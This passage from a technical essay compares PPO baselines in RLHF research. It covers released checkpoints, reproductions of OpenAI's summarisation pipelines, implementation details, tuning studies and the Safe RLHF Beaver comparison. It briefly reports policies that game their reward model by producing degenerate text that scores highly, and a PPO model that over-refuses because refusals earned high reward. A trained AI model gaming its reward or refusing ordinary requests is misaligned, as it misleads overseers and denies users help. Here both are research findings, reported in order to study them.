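If the makers release only the policy with the highest reward, a new method with a win rate of 58% appears to beat PPO by 12 points. If they release all four checkpoints, a team can compare against one with a higher win rate, and the new method loses to PPO by 3 points. The team should choose PPO's stopping point on validation prompts, as it would any other setting, and do the same for its own method.

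Researchers who train models with RLHF already choose among policies saved during a run. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier online RLHF algorithms collapsed after a certain number of training batches, and notes that one can return to a policy saved before the collapse or delay it by lowering the learning rate. *Rufus-Air* tracks its run with a reward-model score on held-out prompts every five steps. Outsiders can choose among a run's saved policies only if the team publishes them.

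Comparing methods at equal KL also requires the SFT model, because KL is calculated from the probabilities that the trained model and the SFT model assign to each response. In the invented example, a new method with a KL of 10 should be compared with the PPO checkpoint from step 1,000. This shows which method gained more from the same movement away from the SFT model.

Rafailov and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in a task that involved continuing film reviews with positive sentiment. They made 22 training runs across several methods, including PPO with target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average reward and its KL from the reference policy, which gave a curve for each method. A released final policy would have contributed only one point to PPO's curve. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL. A sentiment classifier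 supplied the true reward, so in this task the reward couldn't rise while real quality fell.

Resuming a run requires still more saved data. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an RLHF checkpoint should include not only the policy's weights but also the optimiser's state (running averages that affect the size of the next update), the KL coefficient and its schedule, the state of every GPU's random-number generator, the position in the list of prompts and the version of the reward model. A PPO run also needs its value model. With only the policy's weights, a team can start a new run, but the result may differ from what the original run would have produced.

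Being able to continue training matters because a "final" checkpoint may be just the point where its makers stopped. Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 32B Think. According to Ai2's figures, quoted in VentureBeat's *Ai2's new Olmo 3.1 extends reinforcement learning training*, the model gained at least 5 points on AIME, a maths competition, and at least 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. A paper that had used the earlier checkpoint to represent the recipe would have underestimated what the recipe could achieve.

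### What OpenAI's summariser revealed

Huang and colleagues compared their own pipeline with OpenAI's summariser. Their two larger models beat it, which is reassuring but doesn't show that their version of PPO was better, because the models also differed in size and pretraining. The released weights were more useful for learning about OpenAI's method than as a baseline.

When Huang and colleagues sampled from OpenAI's policy, they noticed that its summaries always had fewer than 48 tokens and always ended with an end-of-text token. The human-written reference summaries were also limited to 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had used a step that its paper didn't describe, which they call the "EOS trick" (EOS means "end of sequence").

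In the reconstruction, the policy always generates 48 tokens, even if it produces the end token earlier. The program then discards everything after the first end token and sends the rest to the reward model. If the response has no end token, the program replaces the reward model's score with −1.

The last step is useful because the reward model learns to score a summary only at its end token, so its output at other tokens has no clear meaning. In one example from Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model, the score was 0.65 at the end token, while most earlier tokens had values between about −2 and −7. Without the fixed score, PPO would train on one of these other values whenever a summary had no end token. The fixed score also discourages long responses if finished summaries usually score above −1.

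The evidence for this reconstruction is good but indirect. OpenAI's code for an earlier project contained a similar procedure, which helped Huang and colleagues interpret what they saw. They only suspect that this is the explanation. The outputs alone can't confirm this, because supervised fine-tuning on short summaries also teaches a model to stop. It would help to sample from the SFT model that OpenAI's PPO run started from. If that model often ran past 48 tokens and the PPO policy never did, the change must have come from the reinforcement-learning stage.

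Huang and colleagues needed the policy itself to discover this, because the clue was in how its summaries ended, which a score in a table could not have shown.

### When the public checkpoint is weak

Rafailov and colleagues had less success with a public PPO model. They wanted to compare DPO with PPO on single-turn dialogues from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with preference labels. They found no standard SFT model for the task, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and applied DPO to the result. For PPO, they downloaded ppo_hh_pythia-6B, which others had trained on the same dataset with trlX. They couldn't find a prompt or sampling temperature that made it outperform the pretrained Pythia-2.8B.

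That is a poor result for a model that, going by its name, had more than twice as many parameters. But it doesn't show that PPO made the model worse, because Rafailov and colleagues compared it with the smaller Pythia model, not with the model its PPO run started from. The weights may have been bad, or the model may have needed a prompt format that they didn't try. The dataset is unlikely to be the cause, since Ivison and colleagues' PPO model trained on HH-RLHF did slightly better than its SFT model, although they used a different pretrained model and different tests.

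Rafailov and colleagues then used Best of 128 as a rough substitute for PPO. This method samples 128 responses from the SFT model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. They chose it because it optimizes the same reward as PPO, and because of their TL;DR results. DPO matched or outperformed Best of 128.

Best of 128 shows what the reward model can achieve by choosing among the SFT model's responses, without PPO's training problems. But nobody knows whether a well-trained PPO model would have done better or worse on this task. The dialogue experiment is therefore evidence for DPO against a strong alternative that is too slow for ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about how DPO compares with PPO. The paper's TL;DR experiment is better evidence for that comparison, because DPO and PPO started from the same public SFT model. At a temperature of 0, DPO had a win rate of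 about 61% and PPO had 57%.

The trlX model illustrates the main danger of shared baselines. If ten papers had reported beating it, readers might have counted ten separate results against PPO, when all ten depended on the same file. If each team had trained its own PPO model, some would probably have produced a good one, and readers would have seen from the conflicting results that something was wrong. A shared checkpoint also comes from only one training run, and the same recipe could have produced a better or worse model by chance. Even well-intentioned makers may release a weak model, because someone publishing an example for a library may be satisfied once the code runs.

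Defenders of released checkpoints can reply that the problem was found because the weights were public. Rafailov and colleagues tested the model before relying on it, reported the failure and identified the exact file, so anyone can still check whether they used it correctly. If a team trains an equally weak PPO model and keeps it private, readers see only a low score and cannot investigate it. Once someone finds that a public checkpoint is weak, researchers can replace it and score other teams' released models against the replacement.

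A few checks that take little compute would catch many weak checkpoints before they become standard baselines. A team can test whether the PPO policy beats the SFT model it started from, compare it with Best of N under the same reward model, and look at KL as well as reward in the training logs. In two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs, reward went up, but KL rose to around 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Someone who looked only at reward would have thought both runs had succeeded.

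This reply is convincing only if people carry out the checks. A team whose method beats a downloaded PPO model has as little reason to doubt the result as a team that beats its own rerun, but a reviewer or a rival can test the downloaded model themselves. If the release lacks the SFT model and the reward model, they may find that the policy is weak without being able to tell whether the cause was PPO, the reward model or the starting point.

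## Whether outsiders can rebuild a published PPO result

A team can rerun PPO as a baseline only if people outside the original lab can make the algorithm work. Shengyi Huang, a researcher at Hugging Face, was first author on two attempts to reproduce OpenAI's early RLHF work. The first, in 2023, compared new code with OpenAI's. The second, in 2024, rebuilt the TL;DR summarisation pipeline with other pretrained models and checked whether larger models again wrote better summaries.

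### Matching the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code

In 2019 OpenAI published code that used human preferences to train GPT-2 to continue passages in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Huang, Liu and von Werra rewrote the code in PyTorch in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). Their 2024 ICLR version also covers JAX.

The reproduction needed a run of OpenAI's original code for comparison, which was difficult to get. The code depends on an old version of TensorFlow that doesn't work on A100 GPUs. It also splits one large batch across eight GPUs and can't process the batch in smaller portions, so it runs out of memory on a single V100 and on eight V100s with 16 GB each. It ran only on eight V100s with 32 GB each, which only Amazon's cloud service offered. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so the reproduction used similar public datasets instead.

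The new code then produced learning curves almost identical to the old code's on both style tasks. This is strong evidence that the two programs do the same thing given the same data and settings. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's published results, because those came from the original data.

One obstacle was a difference between the two libraries that a paper's list of settings would not reveal. Both offer Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight updates, but they place a small constant differently:

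$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\kappa_t},\qquad \kappa_t=\begin{cases}\varepsilon & \text{in TensorFlow}\\ \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t} & \text{in PyTorch.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_t$ is a weight after step $t$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $m_t$ and $v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and its square. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly those averages change, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, PyTorch's $\varepsilon$ term at the first step is about $3\times10^{-7}$, roughly a thirtieth of TensorFlow's. After 1,000 steps it is about 80% of TensorFlow's. Weights with small gradients therefore move much further under PyTorch early in training.

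Huang, Liu and von Werra measured the effect by saving the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and training on them with each optimiser. After two epochs they had these results:

| Measure | OpenAI's code | New code, PyTorch's Adam | New code, TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
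| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved about six times as far in KL. The two optimisers performed about equally well in the end on the small version of GPT-2. On GPT-2 XL, the largest version, PyTorch's Adam caused KL to spike, reaching 17.5 in one seed. A team could therefore copy every published setting and still train a noticeably different model.

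The replication left out the 2019 project's summarisation tasks because training was slow and brittle. In one run, which took almost four days, the reward went up, but the model did not learn to copy well-chosen sentences from the source text as OpenAI had reported its model doing. The replicators seem to have used OpenAI's own code for that run, since they priced it on the one cloud machine that the old code required. If so, even the original code did not reproduce the published behaviour, although the substitute data may be the reason.

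### Rebuilding the TL;DR pipeline

In 2024 Huang and colleagues returned to summarisation, this time with OpenAI's later TL;DR project. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for every SFT model, reward model and PPO policy, with four seeds at each size. They kept OpenAI's KL coefficient, its million responses (or episodes) per PPO run and its number of passes over each batch, but much else differed:

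| | OpenAI, 2020 | Rebuild, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | GPT-3-style, 1.3B and 6.7B | Pythia, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B |
| PPO learning rate | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PPO batch size | 512 and 256 | 512 |
| Posts available for PPO | 287,790, less 5% held out | 116,722 |
| Reward-model seeds | best of 3 to 10 | all four reported |
| Judge | paid labellers | GPT-3.5 |

The difference in PPO prompts seems to be a mistake in the rebuild. Huang and colleagues noticed that a million episodes far exceeds the number of posts in the SFT dataset, and made what they call an educated guess that OpenAI had reused that dataset repeatedly. But the appendix to Stiennon and colleagues' paper describes a larger set of posts for reinforcement learning, which doesn't need human-written summaries. OpenAI would have used each of those posts fewer than four times on average, compared with 8.6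 times in the rebuild. The effect on the summaries is unknown.

### Five details that can spoil a run

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details. Five of them guard against errors that can ruin training without crashing the program.

To process texts of different lengths together, a program fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding. The SFT loss excludes padding, so in these programs it also excludes the real end-of-text token, and the model never learns to stop. Its summaries run on until they hit the length limit. Huang and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate padding token.

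They also turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Before any update, PPO's probability ratio should be exactly 1, but with dropout, two calculations with the same weights can disagree. If one gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the other gives it 0.13, the ratio is 1.3, and PPO may clip the token even though the policy hasn't changed. Dropout also makes the KL penalty unreliable, because the penalty compares probabilities too.

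The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end token, so the code has to read the reward there. It locates the end token by finding the first padding token and stepping back one place. If the end token doubled as padding, the code would read the reward at the last word of the summary instead, which is another reason to keep the two tokens separate.

The fixed score of −1 for responses with no end token is part of the EOS trick that Huang and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's policy. Similarly, the 2019 code gave a continuation −1 if it had no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens.

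How strongly the rule discourages unfinished summaries depends on the reward model's scale. The −1 given to an unfinished summary is below the average of zero for human-written summaries, but it isn't always below the score of a finished summary from a model. In two of Huang and colleagues' examples, the 6.9B reward model gave finished summaries from the 1B SFT model −3.4 and −4.0. The trained policies still learned to end their summaries, probably because supervised fine-tuning had already taught them to.

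The last detail is to start the value model from the reward model. A value model with a newly initialised output layer cannot yet predict the reward, so the first advantages it helps calculate are unreliable for updating the policy. A copy of the reward model can already score a finished summary, though PPO still has to train it to make good predictions at earlier tokens. The 2019 code instead initialised the value model's output layer to zero.

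Huang and colleagues explain why each of these details should matter, but they don't report experiments that remove them one at a time. The rebuild therefore shows that the five details work together, but not how much each one contributes. In a related test, Stiennon and colleagues found that giving the value model its own weights led to more reward than having it share a network with the policy. This supports keeping the two separate but doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

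### Results by model size

Larger reward models predicted human choices more accurately. The figures below are averages over four seeds. The news column comes from articles and summaries of a kind the reward models had not seen in training.

| Reward model | Accuracy on TL;DR | Accuracy on news | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.628 | 0.627 | about 0.4 |
| 2.8B | 0.669 | 0.665 | 0.726 |
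| 6.9B | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.767 |

These accuracies look low partly because human labellers also disagree about summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training comparisons. The validation set was also harder than the training set, comparing summaries from 241 different pairs of sources instead of 47. The 1B reward model's accuracy on different validation batches ranged from 0.508, barely better than chance, to 0.771.

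The news results come closest to a direct check on OpenAI's numbers. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models agreed with labellers on news summaries 62.4% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 66.5% at 6.7 billion. The rebuild's models agreed 62.7% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 68.6% at 6.9 billion. The two papers may not have used exactly the same comparisons, but the figures are close for models with different pretraining.

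Accuracy also improved with model size at a similar rate. OpenAI's reward models gained about 1.8 points each time their size doubled. The rebuild's reward models gained 6.1 points between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, or about 2.2 points per doubling.

The rebuild's PPO policies followed the same pattern, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. In OpenAI's study, human labellers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries 61% of the time and the 6.7B policy's about 70% of the time, or 65% after an adjustment for length. Because the judges differed, the rebuild's higher figure doesn't mean that its summariser was better than OpenAI's largest one.

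### Two runs that collapsed

In two of the four 1B PPO runs, reward rose while the summaries got worse. These runs produced text such as whole sentences with no spaces between the words.

PPO was nevertheless optimizing its objective. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the two runs' KL of about 50 and 85 reduced their reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points. Both runs still finished with a higher total reward than the healthy ones after this penalty, so the reward model must have given the damaged text very high scores.

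A weak reward model is a plausible cause. The 1B policies were trained against 1B reward models, which agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance. That is odd, because they matched human choices 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest only that the 1B models had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's. Anyone could test whether the reward model is the cause by training a 1B policy against the released 6.9B reward model, with everything else unchanged.

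OpenAI had also seen overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using a range of KL penalties, and asked labellers to judge the results. As optimisation increased, quality improved and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. OpenAI caused this deliberately by weakening the penalty, whereas the rebuild's two failures happened at the KL coefficient OpenAI had used in its successful 1.3B run. OpenAI had also chosen the best of several reward models before starting PPO, which may have protected that run.

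### A setting that shortened the summaries

Huang and colleagues did test reward whitening, an optional step from the 2019 code. It rescales the rewards in a batch so that their standard deviation is 1 but keeps their average:

$$r' = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu,$$

where $r$ is the reward at one token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation over the batch. With whitening, the policies wrote shorter summaries and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length, policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well. Whitening thus seems to have changed how much the policies wrote more than how well they wrote.

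The paper doesn't explain why whitening shortens summaries, but the formula points to a possible reason. Suppose every summary in a batch has 30 tokens and scores 4.5, and the KL penalties are small enough to ignore. The reward is then 4.5 at the last token and 0 at the other 29, so $\mu$ is 0.15 and $\sigma$ is about 0.81. After whitening, the reward is about 5.5 at the last token and about −0.04 at each of the others. Each extra token therefore slightly lowers the total reward, which favours stopping early. If the summaries scored above about 5.6 instead, $\sigma$ would exceed 1 and each extra token would slightly raise the total reward.

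When a team uses PPO as a baseline, this one optional line of code can change the reported win rate. If a paper says only that it "used PPO", readers can't tell which version was trained.

### How close the rebuild came

The rebuild reproduced OpenAI's trend of better results with larger models, and the trend held across four seeds, apart from the 1B failures. This is good evidence that the general recipe works.

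The rebuild did not reproduce OpenAI's scores exactly, and it couldn't have, because OpenAI has not released its pretrained models or training code for this project. The task is also easy to rebuild. Huang and colleagues chose it partly because summaries are short, so they take less compute to generate and are simpler to judge than chat responses or code. The result gives little assurance about PPO on responses of a thousand tokens, where a single reward at the end must guide many more choices.

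The release partly makes up for this. Its 36 checkpoints and their training logs include the collapsed runs. With these files and the source code, another team can rerun only the PPO stage and compare its reward and KL curves with the originals, much as Huang, Liu and von Werra did earlier with OpenAI's code.

Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first open reproduction of OpenAI's scaling behaviour, but others had already rebuilt the summariser. In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) trained policies of 440 million to 20 billion parameters. Their PPO setup differed considerably from OpenAI's, using a KL coefficient of 0.005, a tenth of OpenAI's, and updating only eight layers of each policy. A single reward model, built on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, scored every policy's responses, so even the smallest policies trained against a fairly strong reward model.

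At 6 and 20 billion parameters, human annotators preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of the same-size SFT model more than 70% of the time. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that their win rates are comparable to the original ones. But they compared PPO with an SFT model, while the OpenAI win rate they plot beside theirs is against human-written summaries, which are harder to beat. In OpenAI's study, even a supervised model of 13 billion parameters beat the human summaries only 43% of the time. The trlX result does show that human judges preferred PPO's summaries to those of the model it started from. The later rebuild did not test this, because it used GPT-3.5 as the judge.

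### PPO pipelines from 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers use the 2024 rebuild's settings or similar ones. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) trains Pythia-1B on TL;DR with the same PPO learning rate, batch size, KL coefficient, clipping range and sampling temperature. The paper describes its settings as mostly standard and readily available, with only a minimal search. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) includes PPO among its baselines and trains its SFT and reward models following a 2024 paper by Huang and others, most likely the TL;DR rebuild. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead starts from existing SFT and reward models based on Pythia-2.8B. It generates a million responses and uses a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

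Outsiders can therefore use the recipe. But the first two of these papers and the TL;DR experiment in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* use models with 1 billion parameters, the size at which half of Huang and colleagues' PPO runs collapsed. This size is popular because it takes little compute to train, not because PPO is most dependable there.

PPO baselines built on the same pretrained model can score very differently. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO and reports that GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to human-written ones 57.3% of the time, up from 48.5% for the SFT model. In *REBEL*, a PPO model of the same size, also built on Pythia, scored 67.4% under GPT-4. The new method in *Value Gradient Flow* scored 68.1%, which is 10.8 points above the paper's own PPO baseline but less than one point above *REBEL*'s. The two evaluations may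 have used different posts, judging instructions or versions of GPT-4, so the ten-point gap between the PPO models can't be attributed to training alone. But it is large enough to cast doubt on how much of the new method's lead comes from the method itself.

The same paper's results on Anthropic's dialogue dataset are another reason for caution. Its PPO model won 45.5% of comparisons with the preferred human-labelled responses, while its SFT model won 46.2%. PPO made no improvement here, although it has improved on SFT models elsewhere with the same preference data.

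*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports a stronger baseline. GPT-4 preferred its Pythia-2.8B PPO summaries to the SFT model's 70.4% of the time, and a separate reward model preferred them 65.8% of the time. This resembles the trlX result, but there is no reliable way to convert a win rate against an SFT model into one against human summaries, so it doesn't show which of the two 2.8B scores above is more typical.

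Moving PPO to a new task and language can be harder. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) trained a reward model that overfitted so easily that the team limited training to one epoch. In early PPO runs, the policy learned to write blank lines, random characters and unfinished word endings, which raised both its reward and its KL. In a later run, a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned slowly and had not improved after 20 epochs on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with reference summaries. DPO did improve the same model. The team had no published PPO result for Icelandic law to compare with, so it could not easily tell whether its settings were wrong or the task suited PPO poorly.

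A published result gives outsiders a target to reproduce, but some of the strongest claims about PPO are unpublished. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert recalls private conversations suggesting that PPO beats DPO by well over 5% on average. In Ivison and colleagues' study, he and his co-authors wanted to see whether they could make PPO work as well as people in industry claimed. They had a working JAX implementation after a few weeks and found that PPO led DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. Industry teams may have better data or settings, or they may have used tests that favour PPO. Lambert notes that the private claims came without details of the tests, so outsiders can't determine whether his group's PPO fell short or the claims were exaggerated.

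## How far tuning changes PPO's score

Poorly chosen PPO settings can leave a model worse than it was before training. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of tuning by adding three changes, one after another, to a plain version of PPO. They tested each version on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, and on CodeContest, a harder set from programming competitions. The model was CodeLlama-34B, which they had already fine-tuned on correct solutions. During PPO training on APPS, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed all of a problem's tests and 0 otherwise.

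| Version | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The APPS columns give pass@5, the share of problems the model solves when it can submit five programs. In the CodeContest column, it can submit a thousand. Plain PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. With all three changes, PPO solved about two and a half times as many as it did without them.

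The settings also determined whether PPO beat iterative DPO. Xu and colleagues trained the same model with iterative DPO on its own programs, which tests had sorted into correct and incorrect. The DPO model scored 34.2% on the introductory problems, 16 points above plain PPO and 10 points below the fully tuned version.

### Why the three changes help

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch:

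$$\hat{A}'=\frac{\hat{A}-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their average and standard deviation. Xu and colleagues report that this stabilises training, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose one program in ten passes its tests, so the average reward is 1, but the value model wrongly predicts 5 for every program. Ignoring the KL penalty, a passing program has an advantage of 5 and a failing one has −5. PPO then pushes down nine programs as hard as it pushes up the one that worked, which adds a lot of noise in a small batch. Here $\mu$ is −4 and $\sigma$ is 3, so normalisation changes the advantages to 3 and about −0.33. The value model's constant error drops out, and the correct program has the largest effect.

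Larger batches matter most when success is rare. If each program a model writes has a 1% chance of being correct, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no correct programs. With 512 programs, Xu and colleagues' default, the chance is 0.6%. In their separate test with CodeLlama-13B, scores rose with batch size at all three levels of difficulty.

The last change concerns the reference model in the KL penalty. Instead of freezing it, Xu and colleagues let it follow the policy slowly, using an exponential moving average:

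$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the weights of the policy and the reference, and $\eta$ is slightly below 1. At their KL coefficient of 0.1, a log ratio of 40 between policy and reference costs 4 points of reward. If the reference has moved far enough to reduce the log ratio to 10, the cost is only 1 point. The policy can therefore learn behaviour that the SFT model rarely shows, which difficult problems may require. The drawback is weaker protection against overoptimisation, because the penalty no longer ties the policy to the SFT model. That risk is smaller with program tests than with a learned reward model.

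Normalisation produced a larger gain than large batches in every column of the table, although Xu and colleagues credit large batches with the biggest benefit. The comparison doesn't settle which matters more, because they added the changes in a fixed order. If they had enlarged the batches first, that might have produced some of the gain that followed normalisation.

Good settings don't guarantee an improvement either. With CodeLlama-7B, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems and the SFT model solved 30.0%.

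Xu and colleagues relate their work to two earlier studies of how much PPO depends on its implementation. *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (Engstrom et al., 2020) is a case study of PPO and its predecessor TRPO, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2023) examines PPO for language models. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) reviews earlier research on PPO and attributes PPO's success partly to auxiliary stabilisation techniques.

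### The same changes on dialogue

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset with Llama 2 7B and scored the responses with an OpenAssistant reward model that they hadn't used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, plain PPO 0.706 and the fully tuned version 0.718. Plain PPO already beat DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678), so the three changes didn't affect the ranking.

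One likely reason is that a learned reward model gives every response a graded score, so even a small batch contains better and worse responses to learn from. In contrast, most programs for a difficult problem fail.

It would be wrong to conclude that PPO needs no tuning for dialogue. Xu and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient $\beta$:

| | $\beta$ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
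| PPO on dialogue, reward | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO on dialogue, reward | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| PPO on APPS, average pass@5 (13B model) | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |

Doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered PPO's dialogue reward by 0.089, about seven times what the other three changes had added. At that setting, PPO would have lost to iterative DPO. On APPS, the same doubling changed the score by only 0.2 points, so a team can't use one task to decide which settings are safe to ignore on another.

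The paper reports no repeated runs, so differences as small as 0.718 versus 0.720 mean little. The evidence that tuned PPO beats ordinary DPO on dialogue is stronger. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties for the rest. Human judges preferred PPO's response 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

### The released Beaver model and a PPO rerun

Xu and colleagues also compared their models with a released checkpoint. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced Beaver, a chat model that they trained to be helpful while avoiding harmful answers. Xu and colleagues scored it alongside models that they had trained from Llama 1 7B, using the reward and cost models that Beaver's developers had released for evaluation:

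| Model | Helpfulness relative to Beaver | Harm (lower is better) | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver (released) | 0 | −6.59 | 89.6% |
| SFT | −2.26 | 0.78 | 46.5% |
| DPO | −2.70 | −6.38 | 93.1% |
| Iterative DPO | −2.79 | −11.86 | 100.0% |
| PPO (rerun) | +0.66 | −10.22 | 98.6% |

DPO's safety rate is 3.5 points higher than Beaver's but 5.5 points lower than the PPO rerun's. A paper that used Beaver as its PPO baseline and reported only safety rates could have reported that DPO outperformed PPO.

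The other columns would have weakened that claim. DPO was much less helpful than Beaver and had a slightly worse average harm score. DPO can have more safe responses and still have a worse average harm score because the safety rate only counts unsafe responses, while the harm score also reflects how far each response is from the boundary.

The other columns also limit what the PPO rerun shows. Iterative DPO was safer than PPO on both measures but much less helpful. A model that refuses every request could reach a perfect safety rate, so a comparison on this task has to include helpfulness.

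### How Beaver's training differed

The gap of nine points in safety rate between Beaver and the PPO rerun doesn't measure the effect of tuning alone, because Beaver's training had a different objective. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a reward model $R$ on the first set of labels and a cost model $C$ on the second. They then used a version of PPO to solve

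$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0.$$

The constant $d$ sets how low the average cost must be. During training, a multiplier on the cost rises while the policy exceeds this limit and falls once responses are safe enough on average, which puts more weight on helpfulness.

Xu and colleagues merged the helpfulness and safety labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. Their PPO run therefore had one reward model, and the pressure for safety never eased. Beaver's training set a limit on average cost instead of maximizing the safety rate, the only measure on which DPO beat Beaver.

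Some of the settings differed too. For the first version of Beaver, Dai and colleagues added a loss, with a weight of 8, that kept training the model on its original SFT data. Xu and colleagues left this loss out. Dai and colleagues also sampled responses at a temperature of 1.2 and went through the prompts three times, while the rerun used a temperature of 1.0 and five passes. The policy's learning rate was almost the same in both, at about 10⁻⁵, and both teams list a KL coefficient of 0.1.

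The version of Beaver also matters. Dai and colleagues trained three versions, and before each of the later two they collected new prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Their annotators judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the third version's. Xu and colleagues don't say which version they scored. It was probably the first, since PKU-Alignment, which developed Beaver, lists no edits to the second version's model card before April 2024, around the time the comparison appeared. DPO might not have had a higher safety rate than the third version.

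In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues trained ordinary PPO on a single overall preference label, and it improved harmlessness much less than their own method did. This seems to conflict with the rerun, where Xu and colleagues also used a single label but their PPO model was safer than Beaver. Both results can be correct, because Dai and colleagues left annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm, while Xu and colleagues' rule put safety first. How a team constructs its preference labels may therefore matter as much as which of the two algorithms it chooses.

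*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses Beaver v1.0 as its Safe RLHF baseline and trains its own method from the same SFT model with Beaver's reward and cost models, so the comparison is well matched. But the paper describes the SFT model as built on Llama 2, whereas Dai and colleagues used the original LLaMA, which PKU-Alignment's *Beaver Model Card* also names. A team that followed the paper's description could start its rerun from the wrong model, which could affect its score. Xu and colleagues' PPO scored one point higher on helpfulness with Llama 2 than with Llama 1.

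### DPO needed tuning too

The DPO model in the comparison with Beaver was probably not plain DPO. On Llama 2, where Xu and colleagues give more detail, DPO trained directly from the ordinary SFT model had a safety rate of only 55.4%. Extra supervised training on safe responses raised it to 71.8%. They then removed preference pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and finally those in which both were safe:

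| Preference pairs used | PPO helpfulness | PPO safety rate | DPO helpfulness | DPO safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without pairs where both are unsafe | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

Xu and colleagues' main comparison on Llama 2 uses the last DPO model and the first PPO model, which gives each method the data that made it safest. This choice is reasonable, but with the most heavily filtered data, DPO beat PPO on both measures. The PPO model often refused to answer, because a reward model trained only on differences in safety gives refusals high scores. The paper's conclusion that PPO always beats DPO therefore holds for its main comparisons, but not for this result in the appendix.

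They trace DPO's dependence on its data to its loss function. Suppose a model can give three responses. The SFT model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss is then

$$\log\!\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big),$$

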